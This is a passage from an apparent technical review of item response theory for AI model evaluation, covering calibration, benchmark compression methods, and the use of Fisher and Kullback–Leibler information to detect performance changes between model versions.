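Researchers disagree about whether AI data justify the 2PL's discrimination parameter. Truong and colleagues found that the 2PL predicted held-out answers no better than the Rasch model, probably because they had too few AI models. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted eight safety benchmarks on up to 192 AI models. Discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected equal discrimination on all eight. The 2PL also fitted Bulut's coding data better, but its ability estimates correlated at 0.995 with those from the Rasch model.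 The Rasch model seems good enough for ranking AI models, but an evaluator who wants to pick the items that best separate them needs the discriminations, which are the hardest values to estimate.

### More than one ability

A single θ can't represent an update that improves arithmetic and damages coding. The multidimensional form gives each model several abilities. With two, it is

P(pass) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

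θ₁ and θ₂ are the two abilities, a₁ and a₂ (the item's *loadings*) measure how much the item depends on each, and d makes the item harder or easier overall. With more abilities, θ and a become longer vectors. Because the terms add up, this form assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognizing a person by voice when the face is hard to see. The assumption is less plausible for a task that needs both abilities, such as writing code to a specification in a language the model barely knows.

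Suppose the old version has a coding ability of 1 and an arithmetic ability of −1, and the update swaps the two. Item 1 depends only on coding, with (coding, arithmetic) loadings of (1.5, 0). Item 2 depends only on arithmetic (0, 1.5), and item 3 depends on both (0.75, 0.75). If the intercept d is zero for every item, the pass probabilities go from 0.82, 0.18 and 0.50 to 0.18, 0.82 and 0.50. The average is 0.50 for both versions, so a Rasch model, which has only one ability, would place them at the same level.

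The analyst has to choose how many abilities to fit. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) tried five settings between 2 and 15, checked how well each predicted held-out answers, and chose 5. Rotating the axes changes every ability and loading but not the predicted probabilities, so "coding" and "arithmetic" are labels that the analyst gives to one of many possible rotations. An evaluator comparing versions has to use the same rotation for all of them.

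### Calibration

So far the item properties were known. In practice the evaluator has to estimate them from the response matrix, which is called *calibration*.

The obvious method is to search for the abilities and item properties that together make the observed results most likely. However, every model added to the matrix brings another unknown ability with it. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) avoids this method because the item estimates can stay biased however many models are in the data. The usual alternative, *marginal maximum likelihood*, assumes that abilities follow a known distribution and averages over it:

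L(a, b) = ∏ᵢ ∫ ∏ⱼ Pⱼ(θ)^xᵢⱼ (1 − Pⱼ(θ))^(1 − xᵢⱼ) φ(θ) dθ

Here xᵢⱼ is the result of model i on item j, and φ is usually the standard normal density. The inner product is the probability of model i's whole row of results if its ability were θ. The integral averages this probability over all possible abilities, and the outer product multiplies the averages across models. This leaves only the item properties to estimate. The software alternates between working out which abilities are plausible for each model, given the current item values, and adjusting the item values to fit. Afterwards it holds the item values fixed and estimates each model's ability.

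The bell curve also sets the scale, which is otherwise arbitrary because adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty changes no probability. An ability of 1 therefore means one standard deviation above the average of the models used for calibration. If the evaluator recalibrates after adding newer, stronger models, the average rises and an unchanged old version gets a lower number. To compare two versions, the evaluator should score both with the same item values.

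An item's discrimination a has no finite best estimate when every model above a certain ability passed the item and every model below it failed, because a steeper curve always fits better. *Priors*, which are assumptions about which values are plausible before seeing the data, prevent this by pulling extreme estimates toward more typical values. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put one prior on discrimination and another on the term that sets overall difficulty.

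If every model passed an item, the data can't set a lower bound on its difficulty. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed such items, along with those that every model failed. That is sensible for measuring differences among existing models, but it also discards potential sentinel items, where a new version's failure would matter most.

### Assumptions about the new version

IRT assumes that a few abilities account for the results and that, once these are known, passing one item gives no further information about passing another. It also assumes that items have the same properties for every model, including versions built after the evaluator calibrated the items.

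The last assumption lets an evaluator compare abilities estimated from different items. If the developer trained the new version on half of the item bank, those items will be easier for it than their recorded difficulties indicate. A panel drawn from that half will then show a jump in ability that a panel drawn from the other half may not. The evaluator also has to administer and score the items the same way each time. Takayama and Shimizu had results for 22 models from two leaderboards, one of which gave systematically higher abilities for the same models. Much of the gap probably arose because that leaderboard recorded whether the model's answer was right, while the other recorded the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

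If the independence assumption fails, as it may for several bugs in one software project, the ability estimate looks more precise than it is.

The assumption of few abilities is easier to test. For pairs of benchmarks, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares a Rasch model with one shared ability to one with a separate ability for each benchmark. Truong and colleagues made a similar comparison across their 22 datasets using AUC, which measures how often a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen fail. On held-out answers, the AUC was 0.83 with one ability per model and 0.87 with a separate ability for each dataset. They take this as a sign that a single ability explains performance well, and it does for predicting answers. But an evaluator needs the remaining differences between datasets to tell whether an update has damaged one skill and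 left the rest alone.

The comparisons by Xu and Wu are strong evidence against monitoring upgrades with a single ability estimate. In the 2PL with positive discriminations, a change in ability moves the pass probability of every item in the same direction. Yet all nine comparisons showed both gains and losses. Either more than one ability changed, or some items changed in difficulty relative to the others. A single ability estimate leaves out much of either change, so the evaluator also needs the item-by-item results.

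Truong and colleagues used ability estimates to track safety across four snapshots of GPT-3.5, which they scored on a safety test called AIR-Bench. They concluded that safety improved between January and June 2023 and declined in November. But they misdated the snapshot labelled 0125, which came out in January 2024. In order of release, the abilities are 0.79, 0.99, 0.02 and −0.63, a small rise followed by two large falls. These figures don't show whether the falls affected all kinds of harmful request or only a few.

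### Few models and many items

AI benchmarks tend to have thousands of questions and at most a few hundred models, whereas human exams often have thousands of test takers and perhaps a hundred questions. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu found that the error in an item's estimated properties shrinks with the square root of the number of models, while the error in a model's estimated ability shrinks with the square root of the number of items. Adding items therefore doesn't improve the estimate of any one item's difficulty, and halving the error in that estimate takes four times as many models.

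Running the same models more often can't replace testing more models. Fifty repeats give a precise pass probability for one model on one item, but only one point on the item's curve. Recording the probability that a model assigns to the right answer helps more. In the simulations, adding 50 models with these probabilities to 100 models with pass-or-fail results improved calibration slightly more than adding another 100 pass-or-fail models. The size of that benefit depends on the low noise in the simulated probabilities, and many commercial and reasoning models don't provide usable probabilities.

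Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how well IRT handles this kind of data. They took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated response matrices under three IRT models, and tried to recover the known values with four estimation methods: marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC (a slower sampling method), variational inference (a faster approximation), and a neural network. The study covered 18,000 simulated conditions.

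The classical methods could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. The faster ones gave unreliable item properties and rankings when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. Both conditions are common in AI evaluation, where a leaderboard may hold a cluster of small open models, a cluster of frontier models and little in between. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) excluded py-irt, a popular variational package, from its tests on real benchmarks because the package was much less accurate in simulations.

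There is no universal minimum number of models. Bulut reports that Jiang and colleagues found 30 test takers too few to recover item properties well. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) cites a classical recommendation of at least 200 test takers for the 2PL. In that paper, a fit with 15 models failed to converge, even with a penalty limiting the discriminations, and the abilities ranged from −15.9 to 11.1. Such values are meaningless on a scale where one unit moves the pass probability from 50 to 73 percent.

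The Rasch model needs less data. Bulut simulated leaderboards with roughly 27 or 54 agent runs, and the estimated difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones. But the simulated agents met the model's assumptions, and real agents may not. Bulut was following advice from Jiang and colleagues that any evaluator can apply. The evaluator fits the model to the real matrix, uses the fitted values to simulate new matrices of the same size, fits the model to those, and checks how closely the new estimates match the values used in the simulation. If the discriminations match poorly, the evaluator should not use them to choose items.

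The number of rows in a matrix can also overstate how many different models it contains. The 1,000 open models in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* include 869 distinct checkpoints and only 50 combinations of model family and size. When that study calibrated the questions separately on two random halves of the models, the difficulties correlated at 0.992. This shows that sampling error is small, but not that the difficulties would hold for a new family, because random halves of such a population contain largely the same families. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports stable difficulties from just 12 models when leaving out one model at a time. That is even weaker evidence, because each fit reuses 11 of the 12 models.

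An item can show discrimination only if the matrix includes models of suitable ability. Takayama and Shimizu's data came mostly from an archived leaderboard of open models, and 58 of the 100 college mathematics questions had a fitted discrimination of zero. Those 58 may have been too hard for most of the models and might separate stronger ones well. For monitoring a frontier model, results from a few dozen models of similar strength may be more useful than results from thousands of weak ones, if the evaluator can get them.

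### Why the best items look better than they are

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether discrimination estimates from one set of models are similar in another. They split their models at random into two halves, fitted the 2PL to each half separately, and took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. Without priors, these items' discrimination in the second half was on average 28 percent of its first-half value on AdvBench and 38 percent on HarmBench, two tests of whether models refuse harmful requests. With priors, it was 68 and 76 percent.

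The items at the top of the list tend to be those whose fitted values have large positive errors, so regression to the mean applies here too. Suppose 400 items all have a true discrimination of 1, and the fitted values scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. The 25 items with the highest fitted values in the first half of the models would average about 2.0 there and about 1.0 in the second half.

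Fisher information grows with the square of discrimination, so an evaluator who uses it to pick items loses more than the percentages suggest. An item that keeps 28 percent of its discrimination has at most about 8 percent of the information that the first fit implied.

Priors clearly help, but retention is an imperfect measure of how much. A prior strong enough to pull every discrimination to the same value would give 100 percent retention and no information about which items are better. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues write that their priors left most of the estimates unchanged, so this probably did not happen here. A more direct check would compare the chosen items with randomly chosen ones on the second half of the models. The evaluator can also choose items using one half of the models and use the other half to estimate how well the finished panel will work.

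### Predicting difficulty from the text of an item

A newly written item has no past results, and running it on a hundred models may cost more than the panel. Truong and colleagues propose *amortized calibration*, which predicts an item's difficulty from its text.

A small language model, Llama 3 8B, converts each question and a short description of its dataset into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text. A linear formula then turns the embedding into a difficulty. Calibration can use the same response matrix, but it estimates the weights in this formula instead of a separate difficulty for each item. After that, estimating a new question's difficulty requires only its embedding. Truong and colleagues fitted one formula per dataset and another for all 22 datasets together. Both approaches predicted answers and estimated abilities about as well as ordinary calibration,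 including on held-out data.

These tests mostly measure performance over many questions, where errors in individual difficulties can average out. In a panel of ten items, a few badly predicted difficulties would matter much more. The method also predicts only the Rasch difficulty, so it can't identify the most discriminating items. It may work less well for agents, whose tasks depend on files and tools that a short description does not capture. In Bulut's coding data, the software project a task came from explained only 7 percent of the variation in difficulty, though a project name contains far less information than the task's full text.

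A new item's predicted difficulty is best used as a prior that the evaluator updates as results come in. The evaluator can also use it to keep clearly unsuitable items out of a panel, such as those far too hard for the version being tested. But the prediction formula is fitted to earlier models' results on similar text, so it can't show which items will become easier or harder for the next version in particular.

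## Shrinking a benchmark to a fixed subset

*Benchmark compression* means running a new model on part of a benchmark and using the results to estimate its full score or its rank among other models. The evaluator must choose which items to run and how to turn their results into an estimate. *Are We Testing Too Much?* reviews 119 papers and sorts the methods mainly by the information they need. Some methods choose items by their text or topic alone, and some use a response matrix from earlier models. Others start with a probe of the new model that takes little compute, compress several benchmarks together, or choose items during the test.

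The survey finds no compression ratio that is safe for every benchmark. It also separates compression, which should reproduce the original scores, from *benchmark repair*, which removes questions that are flawed or that models can answer from the wording of the options. A repaired benchmark may give different scores, and its developers have to validate it as a new test.

### Random and stratified samples

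The simplest method is to run *k* items chosen at random and report the share that the model passes. For a benchmark of *N* items and a model that passes a share *p* of them, the standard error is about

√(p(1 − p)/k × (1 − k/N))

With 100 items from a very large benchmark and *p* at 0.5, the standard error is 5 points. The last factor matters only when the subset is a large part of the benchmark. For 300 items out of 519, it cuts the standard error by about a third. A random sample needs no past results, so it doesn't rely on a new model behaving like old ones.

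A *stratified* sample includes questions from each of several groups in the benchmark. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber et al., 2024) used one as a baseline, drawing nearly equal numbers of questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. Stratifying makes the score estimate more precise only if pass rates differ between groups. For monitoring, its main benefit is that no subject is left out by chance. However, a sample of 100 MMLU questions has only one or two per subject, too few to show that a model got worse at that subject.

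### Anchor points

If earlier models nearly always passed two items together or failed both, running both on a new model seems wasteful. Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2023), in *Anchor Points*, built a selection method on this idea:

1. Run at least ten existing models, the *source models*, on the whole benchmark and record the probability that each one gives to the right answer.
2. For every pair of items, calculate how strongly these probabilities correlate across the models, after converting them to log-odds.
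3. Choose *k* items, the anchor points, so that the remaining items correlate as strongly as possible with their closest anchor.
4. Run the new model on the anchors and average its results, weighting each anchor by the share of the benchmark that it represents.

Vivek and colleagues tested anchor points on six language-understanding datasets, using ten random source models to rank 77 others. With 1 to 30 items, the average rank agreement (Kendall's τ) was 0.61 for anchor points and 0.53 for random items. The advantage shrank as the sets grew toward 100 items, and on larger sets anchor points could do worse than random items.

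Items that models pass and fail together don't always look alike. In the same study, high school physics and college physics questions shared more vocabulary than any other pair of subjects, but they were often not each other's nearest neighbors by model performance.

The method assumes that the old correlations hold for the new model, which is risky when the aim is to find out what changed. Suppose one anchor represents 30 percent of a benchmark, and a new version starts failing half of those items but still passes the anchor. Its true score falls by 15 points, but its estimated score doesn't change. If the version instead fails only the anchor, by chance, the estimate falls by 30 points. Large weights therefore hide changes and make single runs noisier. Vivek and colleagues also found a small group of items that the anchors represented poorly regardless of the random seed or the number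 of anchors. They warn that compression could leave out rarer uses, such as languages with little training data.

### tinyBenchmarks and its two estimators

Most benchmarks record only a pass or a fail for each item, so Polo and colleagues adapted the clustering to such data in two ways. The first groups items by their columns in the response matrix. The second fits a multidimensional two-parameter model and groups items by their fitted loadings and intercept, which describe each item with at most 16 numbers instead of one for every past model. In both cases, the item nearest the center of each cluster represents the rest of the cluster.

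Clusters built from raw passes and fails gave clearly larger errors for 40 models specialized for fields such as code, biology or finance than for ordinary models. Clusters built from item parameters gave only slightly larger errors for the specialized models.

Polo and colleagues also used the fitted model to estimate the full score. Their *p-IRT* estimator (for performance-IRT) counts the real results and fills in the missing ones:

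p-IRT = (1/N) × [Σ yⱼ over items run + Σ Pⱼ(θ̂) over items not run]

Here yⱼ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, θ̂ is the ability estimated from the items run, with the item parameters held fixed, and Pⱼ(θ̂) is the predicted chance of passing item j at that ability. Suppose a model runs 100 items from a benchmark of 500 and passes 84, and its predicted pass probabilities on the other 400 average 0.79. Its estimated score on the full benchmark is (84 + 400 × 0.79)/500, or 80 percent.

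If the IRT model fits badly, those 400 predictions will be wrong in a systematic way. The *gp-IRT* estimator (generalized p-IRT) guards against this by mixing in the weighted pass rate of the cluster representatives:

gp-IRT = λ × Σ wⱼyⱼ + (1 − λ) × p-IRT

λ = b² / (σ²/(4k) + b²)

The weight wⱼ is the share of the benchmark in item j's cluster. The quantity b is the typical error of the IRT predictions. The evaluator estimates b by fitting the IRT model to some past models and predicting unseen results for the others. The quantity σ² is the average variance of passes and fails within one model's results, so σ²/k is roughly the variance of a random sample's pass rate. Dividing by a further 4 assumes that well-chosen items halve the standard error.

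The estimator therefore relies on the IRT model when the subset is small and on the observed pass rate when it is large. If σ² is 0.16 and b is 2 points, λ is 0.2 with 25 items, 0.5 with 100 and 0.8 with 400. In the example above, a weighted pass rate of 82 percent would give a gp-IRT estimate of 81 percent.

With 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, the error averaged about 2 points and rarely exceeded 4. The methods also worked well when Polo and colleagues fitted them to older leaderboard models and tested them on the most recent quarter. All these models date from early 2024 or earlier, so the published subsets are now mainly of historical interest. Polo and colleagues expected larger errors after a rapid rise in capability, or for models that fail easy questions while answering hard ones. They recommended updating the items and parameters periodically.

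Neither estimator was designed to detect change. In the example, four fifths of the p-IRT score consists of predictions based on how earlier models behaved, so a new kind of failure outside the 100 items cannot affect it.

### Compressing several benchmarks together

Benchmarks overlap with each other, and items within a benchmark overlap too. In *metabench*, Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) used results from more than 5,000 models on six benchmarks with 28,632 items in total. They first removed items that were too easy, varied too little between models or correlated weakly with the overall score. Next they drew many random subsets of each benchmark and kept the 350 items that best predicted its score. They then used an IRT model to select the most informative of those items, and a regression to convert the estimated abilities back into benchmark scores.

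Fewer than 3 percent of the items remained. The root mean square error, which gives extra weight to large errors, averaged 1.24 points for the individual benchmarks and was 0.58 points for their combined score. But removing the easiest items discards potential sentinel items.

Another approach is to search directly for the best subset. In *Rethinking LLM Evaluation*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed near-duplicate items and then used a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many candidate subsets, recombines them and alters them at random. With 100 items from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the error in predicting full scores was 1.67 points, compared with 2.43 for the metabench method and 2.85 for random selection. On MMLU the differences were smaller, with errors of 1.83, 2.09 and 2.29 points respectively. Because the algorithm selects subsets only by how well they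 predict full scores, it can drop items on a skill that hardly affected the scores of past models.

### When there are few past models

A new benchmark may have results from only a handful of source models. With ten models, each item has one of just 1,024 possible pass-or-fail patterns, so many items in a benchmark of thousands have identical results. *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with *REP-CORE*, which also uses the source models' *hidden states*, the internal numbers from which a model computes its output.

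REP-CORE records the hidden state at the end of each source model's answer. These states have different formats in different models, so a small neural network converts them to 32 numbers per item, learning to keep whatever helps predict whether the answer was right. The method averages these numbers across the source models, clusters the items, and picks the item closest to each cluster's center. The evaluator runs the new model on only those items. A regression then relates the new model's results to how often the source models passed each item, and predicts its results on the rest. The evaluator needs hidden states only from the source models, so the new model can be a closed commercial one.

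With ten source models and 20 GSM8K items, the average error was 4.7 points for REP-CORE, 5.7 for gp-IRT and 6.0 for random selection. With 50 items, the errors were 3.2, 3.4 and 3.7. Both methods improved modestly on random selection.

On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, REP-CORE and gp-IRT had almost the same average error with 20 items (6.9 and 6.8 points). But gp-IRT's accuracy in predicting individual results was about 9 percentage points lower. Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain that its errors on single items can cancel in the average. An accurate score estimate is therefore weak evidence that a method correctly predicts which items a model passes, and an evaluator needs those predictions to find where behavior changed.

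Other methods rely less on past results. *Scales++* (2025) selects items by the mental skills they require, because future models may not fail on the same items as their predecessors. Using 0.5 percent of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public collection of benchmarks, it predicted full scores with an average error of 2.9 points. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) works with incomplete records, in which earlier models may have answered different questions.

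### Models stronger than the ones used for fitting

A new release is often better than every model in the response matrix, which is a problem for all methods that learn from past models. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) tested how much this matters by comparing 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full results from at least 84 models. In one setup, a random 75 percent of the models served as source models and the rest as new ones. In the other, the source models were the weakest half and the new models were the strongest 30 percent.

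The table gives the average error in points for six of the methods.

| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 200 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, plain average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample, regression | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Anchor points, weighted | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
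| gp-IRT | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| AIPW | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

For similar models, picking 50 items at random and using ridge regression to predict the full score from the results on them did better than most of the other methods. This very simple method fits a linear formula with a penalty on large weights. Trying 10,000 random subsets and keeping the best lowered the error only from 2.9 to 2.7 points. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt conclude that learning how subset results relate to full scores matters much more than choosing the items carefully.

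For stronger models, the same regression was off by 13.6 points, almost three times the error of a plain average. Quadrupling the number of items barely reduced the error, so the problem was bias rather than noise. Part of the reason may be that ridge regression tends to pull predictions toward the average of the models it was fitted to. The IRT methods degraded less, but they lost their advantage, and with 50 items gp-IRT was about as accurate as the plain average.

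Only AIPW (augmented inverse propensity weighting) beat the plain average on both kinds of model. It takes a random sample and predicts the new model's result on every item from the source models' results on that item. It uses these predictions only to correct the sample's pass rate:

estimate = pass rate on items run + (1 − k/N) × (average prediction on items not run − average prediction on items run)

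If the predictions average 74 percent on the items run and 70 percent on the rest, the sample was probably about 4 points too easy, so a pass rate of 70 percent becomes an estimate of roughly 66. If the predictions are useless and the same for every item, the correction is zero and the estimate is the plain average. This makes AIPW safer to use on unfamiliar models, but it also limits the gain. On stronger models, the error fell by about 13 percent with 50 items and 2 percent with 200.

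Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also write that random sampling beats every other method when it gets twice as many items. Their averages for similar models contradict this, since regression on 50 items had a smaller error (2.9 points) than a plain average of 100 (3.3 points). Regression on 100 items did as well as a plain average of 200. The advice to consider simply running more random items is still sensible, especially when the response matrix would be expensive to build.

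When a new version improves or declines by several points, the estimator may misstate the change because the version no longer resembles the models it was fitted to. However, the test was harsher than a typical update, because the estimator was fitted to models in the bottom half of a leaderboard and tested on the top 30 percent, with a gap in between. A team that monitors its own system usually has results from the previous version.

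### Successive runs of one production agent

*Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies this more favorable case. The system was a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users, and its developers kept changing its models, prompts and tools. One run of its 519-question benchmark takes about three hours. The study used 574 runs collected over 52 days, with the 287 from the first 28 days for calibration and the 287 later ones for testing each method.

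To build fixed subsets stratified by difficulty, they fitted a Rasch model, sorted the questions from easy to hard, cut the list into as many equal groups as the subset has questions, and took the middle question from each. They compared these subsets with random samples, adaptive tests and *caching*, which skips questions whose results were stable over the past seven days and fills in the usual result. The table shows the average error in points. Caching has no fixed number of questions, so its row uses the settings that ran about the same share of the benchmark.

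| Method | 100 questions | 200 questions | 300 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 2.94 | 1.79 | 1.18 |
| Fixed subset, stratified by difficulty, gp-IRT | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.99 |
| Caching | 7.36 | 4.62 | 2.48 |
| Adaptive, Rasch model | 2.92 | 1.37 | 0.79 |
| Adaptive, multidimensional model | 1.97 | 1.03 | 0.58 |

The multidimensional adaptive test was the most accurate at all three sizes. The Rasch version was much less reliable on short tests, with an error of 6.46 points at 50 questions, compared with 4.41 for a random sample and 2.81 for the multidimensional version. More elaborate fixed subsets did not consistently reduce error. Clustering questions by past results was slightly better than grouping them by difficulty at 100 questions (2.46 points with gp-IRT) but worse than random selection at 200 (2.12 points). She and Lin suggest that repeated runs of one agent contain fewer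 distinct patterns than results from many different models, which makes the clusters less representative.

Caching estimated scores badly but ranked runs well. At the largest setting in the table, its rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.984, slightly above the fixed subset's 0.981. This is probably because caching at this setting counts a question that passes 95 percent of the time as a certain pass, which shifts every run's score by a similar amount. A worse flaw for monitoring is that caching skips the most stable questions, so it can't detect when one of them starts to fail.

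These errors also exclude run-to-run noise, because She and Lin took the subset's results from the same recorded run that produced the full score. If the noise variance of a single run averages 0.10 per question, as in the earlier example, a full run of 519 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Whether a subset matches the full run to within 0.6 or 1.0 points matters little next to that noise.

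Subsets and parameters from the first four weeks stayed accurate for the next three and a half weeks, which is evidence that compression doesn't always fail on new versions. The amount of history hardly mattered. She and Lin recalibrated on ten windows that all ended on day 28, ranging from 14 runs on a single day to 287 runs. With 200 questions, the fixed subset's error ranged from 1.35 to 1.59 points across the windows, and was 1.41 with the one-day window. They note that the agent was fairly mature and probably changed little from day to day. An update that replaced its underlying model with a much stronger one would be a harder test.

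The fixed subset also worked, without recalibration, on 299 runs from five other families of agents with different tools, models and surrounding software. With 200 questions, its average error was 1.47 points, compared with 1.86 for random samples, and it beat random sampling at 11 of the 12 subset sizes. But results varied between families. In Family A, which had 51 runs, the average error was 1.67 points, but the rank correlation was only 0.51, compared with 0.62 for random samples and 0.97 for the fixed subset on the original agent. The runs in Family A probably had similar scores, as successive versions often do, so even small errors would change their ranking.

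She and Lin say that their measures of score and ranking error "do not directly measure regression detection". An average error of 1.4 points does not show whether a subset would detect a 3-point drop between versions. The errors cancel if the subset overstates both versions' scores by 1.4 points, but if it overstates one and understates the other by that amount, the measured difference is off by 2.8 points, enough to hide most of the drop or create a false alarm. She and Lin recommend that future work measure missed regressions, false alarms and how often a subset leads to the same release decision as the full benchmark.

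The team deployed the difficulty-stratified subsets, in sizes of 100, 200, 300 and 400 questions, rather than the more accurate adaptive test. An adaptive test has to wait for each result before choosing the next question, but the team's evaluation system runs questions in parallel. A fixed subset also has a known cost before the run starts and doesn't require updating ability estimates during it. Most important for monitoring, every version answers the same questions, so developers can compare results question by question whether or not the score moves.

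## Choosing items by Fisher information

The stratified subsets from She and Lin contain both easy and hard questions because they have to represent the whole benchmark. An evaluator who only wants a precise estimate of a version's ability can skip the questions the version will almost certainly get right or wrong. Fisher information, which test designers have long used for human exams, measures how much an answer to a question narrows that estimate.

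### The information in one answer

In the two-parameter model, P = σ(a(θ − b)), the log-likelihood of a single result x (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) is

x log P + (1 − x) log(1 − P)

As θ rises, P rises at the rate aP(1 − P), so the slope of the log-likelihood simplifies to a(x − P). This slope shows how strongly the result pulls the ability estimate up or down. At the true ability it averages zero, and Fisher information is its variance. Since x has variance P(1 − P),

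I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

The product P(1 − P) is largest at P = 0.5, which in this model means θ = b, so an item is most informative about a version whose ability equals the item's difficulty. The maximum information is a²/4, so doubling the discrimination quadruples it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) gives the example of a proof-writing problem with a = 1.53 and b = 1.19. Its information is 0.58 for a model at ability 1.2, roughly the level of Gemini 3, and less than 0.08 for a model at −1.0, roughly the level of Grok-3.

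Items with a pass probability P near 1/2 are preferable even though their single runs have the highest noise variance, P(1 − P), because their pass probability also responds most to ability. A small shift Δ in ability changes P by aP(1 − P)Δ. The square of that change, divided by the noise variance, is a²P(1 − P)Δ², which for a given a is largest at P = 1/2.

If the results are independent once ability is known, their log-likelihoods add up, and so does their information. Ten repeats of an item carry ten times the information of one run. The standard error of the ability estimate is approximately

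SE(θ) = 1/√(Σ Iⱼ(θ))

No unbiased estimator can do better than this, a result known as the Cramér–Rao bound. Halving the standard error takes four times the information.

The choice of IRT model affects which items look best. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found this when it compared the items selected by three IRT variants on a math benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. Under the Rasch model, an item's information depends only on how well its difficulty matches the ability. Under the 2PL, an item with discrimination a = 2 that is one unit too easy has an information of 0.42, more than the 0.25 of a perfectly matched item with a = 1. This ranking is only as reliable as the discrimination estimates, which are often unstable.

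### Measuring a shift between two versions

When an evaluator estimates the abilities of two versions from separate runs, the variance of the difference is

1/I(θ₁) + 1/I(θ₂)

where I is now the panel's total information. The smaller total dominates. If the information is 20 at the old version's ability and 2 at the new one's, the variance is 0.05 + 0.50, and more items matched to the old version would hardly reduce it. A panel needs items that are informative at both abilities, although the evaluator knows only one of them in advance.

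Suppose a panel has 40 items with a = 1.5, each run once per version. If the items' difficulties are close to both versions' abilities, the total information is about 40 × 1.5²/4 = 22.5 at each version's ability. The standard error of the estimated difference in ability is then √(2/22.5), or 0.30. Multiplying by 2.8, as before, gives a smallest detectable shift of about 0.83 logits (the units of the θ scale) at 80 percent power. A shift of that size would lower the pass rate on these items from about 65 to 35 percent. Running each item ten times per version would reduce the smallest detectable shift to 0.26 logits, or about 10 percentage points in pass rate.

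If the items are two logits too hard or too easy, each result can be predicted with 95 percent accuracy. The total information falls to 4.1, and the smallest detectable shift rises to about 2.0 logits. It would take about 220 such items to measure as precisely as 40 well-matched ones.

Spreading out the item difficulties protects against a wrong guess about the versions' ability levels. The table shows the smallest detectable shift, in logits, for two ways of building the 40-item panel.

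| Difficulties | Versions at the panel's center | One logit away | Two logits away |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at the center | 0.83 | 1.08 | 1.96 |
| Spread evenly over four logits | 1.07 | 1.14 | 1.45 |

These figures assume that the items are equally informative at the old and new versions' abilities, which is a poor approximation for large shifts. If all 40 items are two logits too hard, the old version passes about two. An improvement brings the new version's ability closer to the items' difficulty, so a gain of about 1.5 logits is detectable. A decline can remove at most those two passes, which is too few to be significant. Items that are too easy make declines easier to detect than improvements, so a panel meant to catch regressions should include items that the old version usually passes.

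### Kullback–Leibler information

Fisher information describes how well an item separates two abilities that are very close together. Kullback–Leibler (KL) information measures how well it separates any two stated abilities:

K(θ₁‖θ₂) = P(θ₁) log[P(θ₁)/P(θ₂)] + (1 − P(θ₁)) log[(1 − P(θ₁))/(1 − P(θ₂))]

This is the average evidence, in units of log-likelihood, that one answer gives for θ₁ over θ₂ when θ₁ is the true ability. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (2024) calls KL information global and Fisher information local for this reason. When the abilities are close, K is roughly I(θ)(θ₁ − θ₂)²/2, so both measures rank items the same way.

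They can differ when the drop is large. Suppose the old version has an ability of 1 and the evaluator wants to detect a fall to −1. The table compares three items with a = 1.5.

| Difficulty | Old pass probability | New pass probability | Fisher information at the old ability | KL information, new against old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.95 |
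| −1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.86 |

An evaluator who maximizes Fisher information at the old version's ability would pick the first item, which gives the least evidence of this decline. The old version fails that item half the time, so a failure by the new version is unsurprising.

KL selection requires the evaluator to choose which abilities to separate, or to average over a range of abilities. *Adapting cognitive diagnosis computerized adaptive testing item selection rules* describes weighting that average by how plausible each ability is given the answers so far. Chang and Ying found in 1996 that KL selection often reduced error in tests of fewer than 30 items, according to *Components of the item selection algorithm in computerized adaptive testing*. Early in a test, Fisher information may be calculated at an ability estimate that is far from the true ability.

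The advantage can disappear in practice. *Computerized adaptive testing of population psychological distress* simulated shortened versions of a 30-item questionnaire and measured how each person's distress changed between two occasions. Under both kinds of selection, the changes correlated at 0.89 to 0.91 with those from the full questionnaire, even at the lowest precision tested. But those tests adapted to each person during testing, so the choice of selection method may matter more for a fixed panel.

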